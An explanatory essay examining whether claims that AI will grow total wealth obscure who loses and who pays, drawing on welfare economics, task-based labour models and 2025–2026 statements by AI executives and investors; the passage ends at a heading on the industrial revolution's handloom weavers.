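# Whether positive-sum framings of AI crowd out the question of who bears the costs

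## What does a claim that AI makes society richer leave open?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human judgement, such as translating a contract, answering a customer's complaint or writing computer code. The companies that build AI, their investors and many governments expect it to increase economic output, and they often present it chiefly as a source of added total wealth. This growth framing is usually illustrated as an expanding pie.

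The claim that AI makes society richer can be true even if some people end up poorer, such as workers whose tasks AI takes over, companies that lose customers to it, authors whose books were used to train it without payment, and households whose electricity bills rise. Whether growth framings push these losses out of public debate is an empirical question. Studying it first requires understanding what a statement about total wealth implies for individuals. Economists have fairly exact terms for this.

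### Total gains and individual losses

A change is positive-sum when its total gains exceed its total losses, whoever receives them. It is a Pareto improvement only if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. The looser Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Compensation means a payment or service that makes up for some or all of a loss.

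An invented country has two groups, the owners of translation companies and the translators who work for them. Each group earns 100 a year. After the companies adopt translation software, the owners earn 150 and the translators 80.

| | Owners | Translators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After, with no payment | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| After, if owners pay translators 20 | 130 | 100 | 230 |
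| After, if owners pay translators 35 | 115 | 115 | 230 |

The owners have gained 50 and the translators have lost 20, so the change is positive-sum, with a net gain of 30. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because the owners could give the translators 20 and still be 30 ahead. It is not a Pareto improvement, because the translators are worse off. It would become one only if the owners, or a government that taxes them, actually compensated the translators for their loss.

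Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test in 1939, when economists had largely given up comparing one person's happiness with another's and needed some other way to judge reforms that help some people and hurt others. Kaldor's example, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor considered whether the landowners should be compensated a "political question" on which an economist as such had little to say. Hicks did not recommend payment in every case either, though he urged reformers to say explicitly which compensation policies would be appropriate. The test is therefore designed not to require payment. Someone who says that AI will make the country richer is making, at most, a Kaldor–Hicks claim, but a listener may easily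 take it for a Pareto claim.

The test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass when the economy ends up with more of one good and less of another. The contradiction doesn't arise if there is only one good, as in the translation example, or if relative prices stay the same. AI is unlikely to leave relative prices unchanged, so a conclusion based on adding up everyone's money gains is less reliable than it looks.

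Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, worked out when AI could be a Pareto improvement. If redistribution costs nothing and markets otherwise work well, an innovation that raises output can always leave everyone better off, but they stress that whether it does depends on taxes, patents, competition law and other institutions. Redistribution usually costs something. Suppose half of what the owners pay is lost to administration, tax avoidance and reduced effort. The owners must then give up 40 to deliver 20 to the translators, which still leaves the owners 10 ahead. If two-thirds is lost, they must give up 60, more than the 50 they gained, and no payment can make both groups better off. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that workers who resist the technology in that situation are acting rationally. They think a society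 willing to change several institutions at once can probably avoid that situation, though they do not rule it out.

Where markets work badly enough, an innovation can even leave everyone poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is the rise in farm productivity around 1900. Crop prices fell, farmers' land lost its value, farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and city workers lost farmers as customers. Korinek and Stiglitz do not suggest that AI will necessarily have this effect. They also acknowledge that hardly any innovation is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves no one worse off, if every individual is counted, since even a successful new product ruins some competitor. The standard is therefore useful only for fairly broad groups, and the mere fact that someone loses is a weak objection to AI.

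Korinek and Stiglitz add an argument for compensation that does not depend on sympathy for the losers. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be innovators or workers, they would insure against technology that cut workers' wages, and those who became innovators would pay the claims. Voluntary contracts would then produce something much like redistribution. Nobody sells this insurance, partly because nobody can write a contract about an invention that does not yet exist. On this view, a programme that compensates displaced workers substitutes for a missing insurance market. They acknowledge that the argument has a limit, because innovators who had insured away all their returns would have little reason to innovate.

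### Many divisions are better than none

In the translation example, any payment above 20 and below 50 leaves both groups better off than they were before the software. Within that range, both groups welcome the software but disagree about how large the payment should be. A positive-sum situation therefore still contains a conflict, and the Pareto criterion cannot resolve it. CORE Econ's *Property and power*, a unit in a free economics textbook, illustrates this with two people dividing a fixed sum. Giving one person 99.99 dollars and the other one cent is Pareto efficient, because the second person can gain only if the first loses.

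Power, including the power to walk away, determines which of the possible divisions happens. In a worked example in CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, a worker would get 50 and a business owner 60 if they did not deal with each other, but together they can get 220. The owner makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and needs to give the worker only slightly more than 50, so the worker gets 51 and the owner 169. If the worker could get 80 elsewhere, the worker would get 81 and the owner 139, although the total would still be 220. In CORE Econ's *Sharing the economic benefits*, each gets 110 under rules that favour neither side. CORE Econ's *The rules of the game*, from the textbook's newer edition, distinguishes structural power, which is the value of a person's alternatives, from bargaining power, which governs how the two sides share the surplus over those alternatives.

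AI can change both the joint total and the worker's alternative. Suppose it raises the total from 220 to 250 but also does the kind of work this worker could have found elsewhere, so the worker's alternative drops from 80 back to 50. The owner's best offer then falls from 81 to 51. The worker accepts voluntarily because 51 is better than 50, and both sides are better off than they would be with no deal. But the worker is 30 worse off than before AI. Claims that AI benefits everyone who chooses to deal with it are often based on a comparison with no deal, but working out who bears the costs requires a comparison with the past.

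### How a technology changes what workers earn

The figures so far are based on the assumption that some workers lose. Whether they do depends on how the technology affects demand for their labour, and the standard analysis starts from tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a range of tasks (for a shirt: design, spinning, weaving, accounting, sales), each done either by people or by machines and software. Displacement occurs when machines or software take over tasks that people were paid to do, and it lowers the demand for labour. Higher productivity raises that demand, because the automated tasks become cheaper, output grows, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks, which did not exist before a technology and in which people have an advantage over machines, also raise the demand for labour. For example, software replaced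 some clerical work and created jobs in programming, database design and computer security.

These effects show up in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. For a single industry, Acemoglu and Restrepo use the identity

wage bill = value added × labour share,

where value added is the industry's sales less what it buys in from others. In the simplest version of their model, tasks lie along a line of length one that runs from N − 1 to N. Machines do every task up to a point I, people do the rest, and the labour share equals N − I. Automation raises I and so lowers the labour share. New tasks raise N and so increase it.

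With N = 1 and I = 0.4, labour's share is 60 per cent, so an industry with a value added of 100 pays out 60 in wages. If automation raises I to 0.5, labour's share falls to 50 per cent. The wage bill then falls to 55 if value added rises to 110, but grows to 65 if value added rises to 130. The break-even point is 120. Automation on its own always reduces labour's share of the industry, but whether it also reduces the wage bill depends on how much it adds to output. The automation most dangerous to workers is therefore the mediocre kind, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", because it displaces people while saving little money. Their 2019 example was poor-quality automated customer service.

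Highly capable AI is not necessarily safe for workers, because the productivity effect helps them only if firms still need people for some tasks. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, point out that when a technology automates an activity almost completely, firms can expand that activity without hiring anyone. Much then depends on whether other industries can make good use of the displaced workers.

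New work has sometimes made up for the work lost to automation, and sometimes it has not. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread through American agriculture, labour's share of the sector's value added fell from 33 per cent in about 1850 to 17 per cent in about 1870. Total demand for labour in the United States still grew, because activity shifted towards industry, which paid out more of its income in wages and was creating new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987 displacement by automation reduced labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. They inferred these figures from changes in industries' labour shares that wages and the cost of capital could not explain. The method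 assumes competitive markets, so if companies gained pricing power in those years, some of the effect would appear in the estimates as displacement.

#### Average output and the wage

Popular accounts often assume that pay rises with output per worker, a belief that Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call the "productivity bandwagon". The belief is weak because "productivity" can mean either the average output of all workers or the marginal product, the output that one more worker adds. Statistics usually report the average, but in a competitive labour market the wage follows the value of the marginal product, since no employer gains by paying a new recruit more than the recruit brings in.

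Average output per worker can rise while the marginal product, the output one more worker would add, falls. Suppose ten people at a call centre each answer 50 calls a day, and an eleventh would answer another 50. The average and the marginal product are both 50. The company then installs a chatbot that handles 600 simple calls a day. The staff are left with the difficult calls, which take longer, so each person answers only 40. The centre now handles 1,000 calls a day with the same ten people, and average output per worker has doubled to 100. But an eleventh person would add only 40 calls. If the value of a call has not changed, the most the company would pay for that person has fallen by a fifth.

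Economists often assume that average and marginal product rise together, and in one widely used formula for output, the Cobb–Douglas function, they are always proportional. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that no theorem guarantees this in general and that automation widens the gap between the two. When the gap is wide enough, the wages of a whole trade can collapse while its industry booms, as happened to Britain's handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century. Even if marginal product rises, employers may keep most of the gain when workers have little bargaining power.

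The damage also spreads beyond the automated job, because displaced workers look for work elsewhere. In the chatbot example in *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), displaced customer service staff compete for other jobs that require little training and push down pay there, while companies bid up the pay of AI engineers and the owners of capital earn higher returns.

#### A model in which output rises and some wages fall

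*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) puts these mechanisms into a model of a whole economy with three groups of workers. The first group does tasks that AI can also do, such as routine coding or translation. The second, which includes machine learning engineers, can either build AI or work elsewhere. The third, which includes nurses and managers, uses AI but neither competes with it nor builds it. Because the first group competes directly with AI, its wage equals the price of AI and falls as AI improves. The second group's wage rises faster than total output because AI developers and other employers compete for the same workers. The third group's wage rises at the same rate as total output.

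Wages can diverge widely even when growth is modest. Jackson and Kanik chart an economy with equal numbers of each kind of worker, and in one version only the engineers build AI. If AI becomes three times as productive as it was when companies first found it worth using, their formulas give a rise of about 10 per cent in total output. The engineers' wage rises by about 65 per cent and the nurses' by 10 per cent, while the wage of the workers who compete with AI falls by about 45 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. In this version, the competing workers' wage keeps falling for as long as AI improves. If those workers can also help to build AI, their wage eventually stops falling and begins to rise with output.

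Because total output has grown, a range of taxes and transfers would leave every group better off than before. Jackson and Kanik reach this conclusion by assuming that people work just as much however heavily their wages are taxed. That assumption removes the cost of redistribution that worried Korinek and Stiglitz. How large the transfers would have to be in practice is a separate question.

A falling labour share, by contrast, does not show that workers are worse off. If labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent while output grows from 100 to 150, labour income rises from 60 to 75. Athey and Scott Morton quote the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2021 described a future in which capital receives almost all income while labour's small remainder keeps growing quickly. They reply that the outcome for workers depends on what their income will buy. If the goods and services that AI helps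 to produce stay expensive, higher money wages may not make workers better off.

#### Whose wealth, and how much of the economy

Expectations of large gains from AI usually rest on the idea that it is a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) introduced this concept to describe technologies such as steam power, electric motors and computers. Many industries use such a technology, it has room for continued improvement, and its progress makes their research more productive. If AI fits this description, the gains could be very large. But because so many industries would use it, displacement could also reach many occupations at once, leaving displaced workers fewer unaffected trades to move into.

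The claim also leaves open which society is meant. Athey and Scott Morton model a country that imports its AI from a foreign supplier that can set prices. Companies adopt AI because it lowers their costs, and they ignore the effect on wages and the fees that leave the country. National welfare can then fall even if the world as a whole gains. Athey and Scott Morton assume that all AI profits go abroad. This fits a country with no AI industry of its own, and they suggest it may also approximate a country where domestic AI profits reach few people.

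### Three versions of the crowding-out claim

The crowding-out claim is that a growth framing causes people or institutions to pay less attention to who bears the costs, or to do less about it. The economics shows that there are costs to overlook, but it cannot show that the framing causes anyone to overlook them. Korinek and Stiglitz came close to making the claim in 2017, when they remarked in passing that the conditions for shared gains "often get lost in the debate" about AI, but they did not measure this. The claim becomes testable once it is split by where the effect is supposed to occur.

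The attention version of the claim is that people who hear about AI's total gains think less about its losers. To test this, researchers could give one randomly chosen group a passage about AI's economic benefits and another group a neutral passage, then ask everyone to list the effects of AI and say how much the government should spend on displaced workers. The claim gains support if the first group mentions losers less often or wants to spend less. It loses support if the groups don't differ, or if the first group mentions losers more often or wants to spend more. An increase is quite possible, since someone who has just read that AI will create enormous wealth may conclude that there is plenty to share. Researchers should also ask how large people think the losses will be, because readers who come away believing that few workers will lose their jobs have changed their minds about the facts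 rather than forgotten to consider those workers.

The agenda version of the claim is that governments adopt a growth framing and then leave costs out of their strategies, hearings and bills. An AI strategy with no chapter on displaced workers is weak evidence for this, because a government may omit the subject when companies have lobbied it, money is short, or the losses have not yet appeared. Better evidence would come from comparing governments that face similar losses but frame AI differently, or from following one government before and after its framing changed. Documents that discuss growth and costs together count against the claim, as do growth-minded companies that raise the subject of costs themselves. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who said in 2025 that the response would involve taxes on people like him and perhaps on AI companies.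 They also quote OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and proposed in 2026 that governments rely more on taxes on capital. Such statements are hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that talk of growth silences talk of costs, although they do not show that any legislature has acted.

A third possibility is deferral, which can happen even when the question of who bears the costs gets plenty of attention and is on the agenda. Politicians or companies acknowledge the losers, promise to compensate them out of future growth, and never do. Korinek and Stiglitz give a reason to expect this. Innovators who say they will support workers once they are rich enough can always say they are not rich enough yet, and as their wealth grows, so does their political influence to resist paying. Korinek and Stiglitz also give a reason to expect the opposite, at least in a democracy where workers are the majority. Innovators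 who want to keep their position there would do well to share, though each would rather leave the sharing to the others.

Evidence for the deferral version would be cases where compensation was promised for a set date or on a set condition, growth followed, and the compensation did not. The evidence would be stronger if opponents of compensation were on record arguing that the country should wait for more growth. Laws that delivered compensation as promised would count against the deferral version, as would schemes that automatically tie payments to output or profits. Most such promises about AI are not yet due. Earlier technologies and past openings to trade offer a fairer test because the growth has already happened and we can check who received what.

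## What do AI firms and their investors say about who will lose and who will pay?

The people who build and finance AI have a strong reason to emphasize its gains, so their essays and speeches are a good place to check whether talk of growth leaves out the losers. Three essays from May and June 2026 take different views. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief executive and chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that the gains will spread if everyone can use AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that AI may bring both very fast growth and very high inequality, and that governments would then have to share out the gains.

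### "There is no fixed amount of work"

Economists have long answered fears of mass unemployment by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. If it did, every task a machine took over would leave less for people to do. George (2026) argues in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* that predictions of permanent mass unemployment rest on this mistake.

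George agrees with the pessimists that the price of thinking is collapsing. He argues that when a useful input becomes cheap, businesses use more of it and make products that would have been unprofitable before. (In the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it.) He thinks people will buy the extra output because human wants have no fixed limit, and companies will need workers to produce it. George therefore expects AI to "enlarge the size of the pie" and raise demand for labour. His main precedent is farming, which employed roughly a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 per cent by 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the workers moved into factories, shops, offices and hospitals.

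This is a good reply to anyone who thinks each task done by AI is a job lost. It does not guarantee that total employment won't fall, because that depends on how much demand grows. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work of drafting a contract. Lawyers will have as much drafting to do as before if clients want ten times as many contracts, but only half as much if they want five times as many. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some products has a limit, since few households want a third car, but he finds it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking is near such a limit.

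Even unlimited demand for thinking need not be demand for human thinking, though. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, accepts that there is no fixed lump of labour and that displaced farm workers found other jobs. In his account they could do so because farm machines could not also do the factory work. He would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat with AI, for several reasons:

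- AI is improving faster than people can retrain.
- It covers a wide range of mental work at once. A graduate shut out of finance could once have turned to consulting or law, but AI may disrupt all three together.
- It seems to be climbing from less skilled to more skilled work within each field, so the people it displaces may be those who find retraining hardest.
- Earlier machines left gaps for people to fill, while AI companies find the gaps in their models and often close them within months.

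Amodei also considers comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. He argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the small costs of dealing with that person could outweigh the benefit. People might still be able to sell their labour, but only for very low wages. Anton Korinek went further, telling the New York Times in February 2026 that if companies succeed in building AI that matches people across the board, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*).

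The lump-of-labour objection does not apply to this version of the fear, because Amodei and Korinek do not assume a fixed amount of work. They expect AI to become able to do most work, both old and new. The history of tractors cannot settle whether it will, because that depends on how AI develops.

#### Total jobs and particular workers

George's argument is about the total number of jobs in the economy, so someone can accept all of it and still expect particular workers to lose. By his count, spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs in the United States and added about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts. The net gain of about half a million jobs doesn't show how many bookkeepers became analysts, or what happened to the pay of those who didn't.

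His example of travel agents has the same problem. Travel agencies now have about half as many people on their payrolls as in 2000, and George writes that the others "found work elsewhere in the economy". His evidence is that the share of the whole population in work, adjusted for ageing, has barely changed. That share would be the same if many former agents had taken worse jobs, or had retired early while younger people found work in other industries. He adds that average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the overall average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. This is good news for those who stayed, unless the average rose partly because the lowest-paid agents left. Researchers would have to follow the displaced agents individually to find out whether they ended up worse off.

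At one point, discussing the service industries that grew up around newly wealthy customers, George writes that "the net result left everyone better off" and cites a large rise in median wages. But the median is the wage of the worker in the middle, and it can rise while many people below it, or in declining trades, earn less. He has evidence of a positive-sum change but describes it as a Pareto improvement, which would leave no one worse off.

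He does admit that some workers will lose. He says that technology "upended the career prospects for the median farmhand", that for some jobs AI is "an existential threat", and that there will be "painful transitions". He expects the number of customer service representatives and medical transcriptionists to fall, and he acknowledges research finding that entry-level jobs have become harder to get in occupations where AI can do much of the work. He proposes sympathy and efforts to smooth the change, including retraining, which he says his firm is proud to support. He does not discuss who should compensate a 55-year-old transcriptionist whose new job pays less than the old one.

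### Access as the way to share the gains

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) starts with a rural American town in the 1920s, where people hauled water, washed clothes by hand and stopped much of their work at sunset before electricity arrived. Electricity reached households unevenly, but "as access spread, ordinary life changed", and people found uses for it that nobody had planned. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to follow the same course. They argue that technology has reliably brought prosperity over time, so everyone should be able to use as much AI as they need. One of OpenAI's three main goals is to give every person on Earth a personal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields.

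They do not say that this will happen by itself. They write that technologies can concentrate power or spread it, and that a good future can't be one in which a few institutions control most of the capability and "most of the upside". They commit to the principle that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity. An opportunity does not guarantee a share, and they do not say how large a meaningful share would be or who would provide it.

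The comparison with electricity works best for people as users. Cheap AI can help someone understand a medical bill or start a business, just as an electric pump saved a farmer from carrying water. The comparison works less well for people as earners, because AI can also do the work that some of its users are paid for. Having the best translation software doesn't protect a translator's income if her clients have the same software. Wider access increases both the software's benefit to her and her loss of income.

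The essay also omits who paid for access. Electricity, its precedent, reached most American farms only after the federal government began lending money to build power lines in the 1930s. Altman and Pachocki measure the century's gains by average increases of about 23 years in lifespan and "about 50% or so" in real income. The income figure is oddly low, since American output per person was about five times as high in 2000 as in 1929. Even if the figure were corrected, an average would not show whether anyone lost.

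### Altman's earlier answers

Five years before that essay, Altman (2021) gave a much more specific answer in *Moore's Law for Everything*. He predicted that AI would create "phenomenal wealth", push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from workers to owners of capital. If public policy did not adapt, he wrote, "most people will end up worse off than they are today".

Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in cash. The fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would roughly double in ten years, but that the tax itself would reduce their value by 15 per cent. A 2.5 per cent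 levy on the resulting total of about $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to the $13,500 a year that he promised.

In the same essay, Altman gives one of the clearest statements of a growth framing by any AI executive. He contrasts making the pie "as large as possible" with dividing it "as fairly as possible", and says society does much better when it concentrates on the first. But he also proposes a large annual transfer from owners to everyone else, so in his case putting growth first did not crowd out the question of who should pay.

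The essay also proposed delaying the full rates until the economy had grown by 50 per cent from the date of the law, an increase that had taken 13 years at the pace up to 2019. Smaller payments would start sooner. This rule is better for the losers than a vague promise to share later, because anyone can check whether the condition has been met. Altman offered the plan as a conversation starter, and he was still discussing it a year later with the tax expert William Gale, in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*.

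In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. He mentioned giving everyone a "compute budget", a ration of computing power for using AI, but also saw many ways in which "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" would achieve the same result. He did not return to his land tax, though he expected the price of land and luxury goods to rise, perhaps dramatically. Higher land prices are a problem for renters whose pay is falling.

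In March 2026 Altman told an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital. He said this changes if people in many current jobs find it hard to "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI. When asked, in effect, for a remedy, he said, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." Lichtenberg (2026) reported the remarks in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, along with Altman's forecast of a "painful adjustment" over the next few years.

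Altman's position did not move steadily from taxes to access. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund seeded with donated company shares, according to Fortune (2026). In May Altman told a conference in Sydney that AI would not cause a "jobs apocalypse", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", and that the effect on entry-level office jobs had been much milder than he had predicted. Commonwealth Bank, which hosted the conference, quotes him in *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) as "delighted to be wrong about that".

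Part of the change may be an honest response to evidence, since someone who expects fewer losers has less reason to propose compensation. But Altman was still worried about labour when *Three Observations* favoured cheap AI over taxes, more than a year before the Sydney speech. A mild effect by 2026 also doesn't refute his 2021 argument, which concerned AI far more capable than any then in use.

### Very fast growth and very great inequality

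In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argues that if AI can do most mental work far better than people, it should speed up science, technology and business and make the economy grow very quickly. For the same reason, it could replace human workers more generally than any earlier technology. Debates about tax usually assume that growth is fragile and that reducing inequality puts some of it at risk. Amodei suspects that AI will weaken this assumption and leave the economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". The difficult task would then be ensuring that everyone shares in the growth.

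For a moderate disruption, he suggests training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take lower-paid work. Full wage insurance would pay the translators in the previous section's example the 20 they lost. Wage insurance comes closest to compensation of the measures in these essays, because the payment depends on the size of the loss. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund it.

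The argument holds only if both halves of the forecast, job displacement and rapid growth, come true. In January Amodei suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year might be possible, which would double the economy in roughly four to seven years. At that rate, governments could support displaced workers and still leave the owners much richer. If AI displaced many workers but growth stayed ordinary, the same support would take a far larger share of everyone else's income.

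Little of the predicted displacement is visible so far. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a rebuttal. McCrory's evidence counts against the early end of Amodei's range, but the range runs to 2030, and Amodei wrote in January that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs.

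Amodei's public statements have also varied. In May 2026, as Lichtenberg recounts, he took a view similar to George's, saying that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, people expand the remaining 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. A month later he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

A more serious difficulty is that a government must still choose to tax the fast growth that Amodei says "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". In his January essay, he feared that a small group could become rich enough to control government policy, while ordinary people lost the influence that comes from being needed as workers. John D. Rockefeller's fortune at its height equalled about 2 per cent of American output, and Amodei calculated that Elon Musk's had already passed that share. Korinek and Stiglitz had earlier warned that inequality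 could block the redistribution it makes necessary.

Amodei appeals mainly to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". That may persuade some of them, but, as Korinek and Stiglitz noted, each would rather let others pay.

### Gains, losers and payers compared

The table below shows how specific each speaker was. "Commitment" here means something the speaker or their company pledged to do, rather than a policy recommended to governments.

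| Text | Gain claimed | Losers named | Payer named | Commitment made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | "Phenomenal wealth" and falling prices | Most people, if policy does not adapt | Large companies and landowners, at 2.5% a year | None |
| *Three Observations*, 2025 | "Astonishing" growth | Labour, in general terms | None | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Growth of perhaps 10–20% a year | Entry-level office workers; people with lower cognitive ability | Taxpayers, possibly AI companies in particular; wealthy donors | Founders pledge 80% of their wealth to charity; Anthropic matches staff donations |
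| Altman's remarks reported by Lichtenberg, March 2026 | "Abundance" | Workers who cannot compete with AI | None | None |
| George, May 2026 | A larger economy with more and better jobs | Customer service staff, medical transcriptionists, some entry-level workers | None | Support for retraining, with no amount given |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Faster growth and a personal AGI for everyone | None | None | A goal of "widely shared" gains, with no amount given |
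| Amodei, June 2026 | "Extremely rapid" growth | Displaced workers; electricity customers | Relevant companies or people with capital gains; AI companies for electricity | Anthropic pledges to absorb electricity price rises; money to promote its policy proposals |

The speakers who predict the greatest gains also discuss the losers. Altman in 2021 and Amodei in 2026 expected more growth than George did, and they also described more people losing. This is further evidence against the simplest form of the crowding-out claim, although we can't tell from a handful of essays how their readers reacted.

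Most of the speakers were far less specific about payment. Only Altman gave a tax rate, in 2021, and he later stopped mentioning it. The largest private commitment in the table is the Anthropic founders' pledge, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers more newsworthy than some of Amodei's warnings. A charitable gift can do great good, but the donor chooses who receives it, and a customer service worker who loses her job to AI has no claim on the money. The electricity pledge is closer to compensation because it concerns a specific cost to specific people.

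### What other companies say

OpenAI and Anthropic are not typical of the industry. In an April 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil sorted participants in the jobs debate into the "excited", the "patient" and the "alarmed". Tawil placed Marc Andreessen, co-founder of George's firm, among the excited, and Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, among the alarmed. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* that within about two months Altman had withdrawn his forecast of heavy job losses and Suleyman had retreated from his comments about automating white-collar work.

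Executives at other large companies were also talking more about new jobs, according to a July Wall Street Journal story that the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed in *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said there should "in theory" be more jobs in future if companies raise people's productivity faster than they automate their work. That condition makes the outcome depend partly on what companies like his decide to do. Meta had begun cutting 8,000 jobs in May. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke of AI's potential to create jobs a year after announcing that AI would shrink the company's workforce, though Amazon says its later cut of 16,000 jobs had nothing to do with AI.

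Lichtenberg noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted a "kind of new renaissance" after a shakeout lasting about ten years. Ten years is a quarter of a working life, so even if the renaissance comes, many people could never recover what they lost in the shakeout.

Musk makes the most generous promise. At the White House in September 2026, he said that AI and robots would most likely bring an "age of abundance" with "universal high income" and better healthcare for all (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also said jobs would evolve and not disappear. A universal high income would more than compensate most displaced workers if someone paid it. The phrase describes what people would receive, but not whether the money would come from taxes, company profits or somewhere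 else.

### What the speakers stand to gain

All of these people have money at stake, though not all of their interests favor optimism. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI companies. Lichtenberg observes that if the public comes to see AI as destroying jobs, governments may regulate it and businesses may adopt it more slowly, which would hurt those investments. George's post includes a notice that the views are his own, not the firm's. OpenAI sells access to AI, so when Altman and Pachocki recommend wide access as the way to share the gains, they are also recommending more use of their product.

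Predicting great disruption can be profitable too. A technology that could do the work of half the junior staff in every office would be very valuable, and a warning about it can persuade investors of that as easily as an advertisement can. In January Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year in revenue and being worth about $30 trillion in total. Anthropic's reputation for caution also helps it win business customers, which is why Kahn calls the essay partly a "marketing message", though he adds that this does not make it insincere. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, has said that AI could automate 80 per cent of jobs by 2030 and that income will shift sharply from labour to capital. If he is right, owners of AI companies will be among the main beneficiaries.

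The labour economist David Autor offered two explanations for executives' more cheerful tone in mid-2026, both quoted by 凤凰网科技. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was not collapsing as they had expected, and they may have realised that it is bad business to say your great new product will wreck the economy. Both are plausible, and it is hard to judge between them from public statements. Statements against the speaker's interest are more informative, such as Amodei's support for taxes on his own company, although this costs Anthropic nothing until a government passes such a tax. McCrory's finding also goes against his interest, since it weakens his own chief executive's best-known prediction.

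Companies describe losses much more thoroughly when the law requires it. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) writes that the company's filing for its 2026 share offering devotes that many words to investors' risks and few to risks for everyone else. This imbalance is to be expected in a document written for people buying shares. Chakravorti argues that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus covering the risks to the public.

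## Did British workers share in the gains of the industrial revolution?

The industrial revolution was the spread of machine production in Britain, usually dated from the 1760s to the 1830s. It ended long enough ago for historians to check who gained and who lost. British workers were far better off in 1900 than in 1770. Historians disagree about how long the average worker waited for this improvement, but they agree that some trades were ruined in the meantime.

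### The handloom weavers

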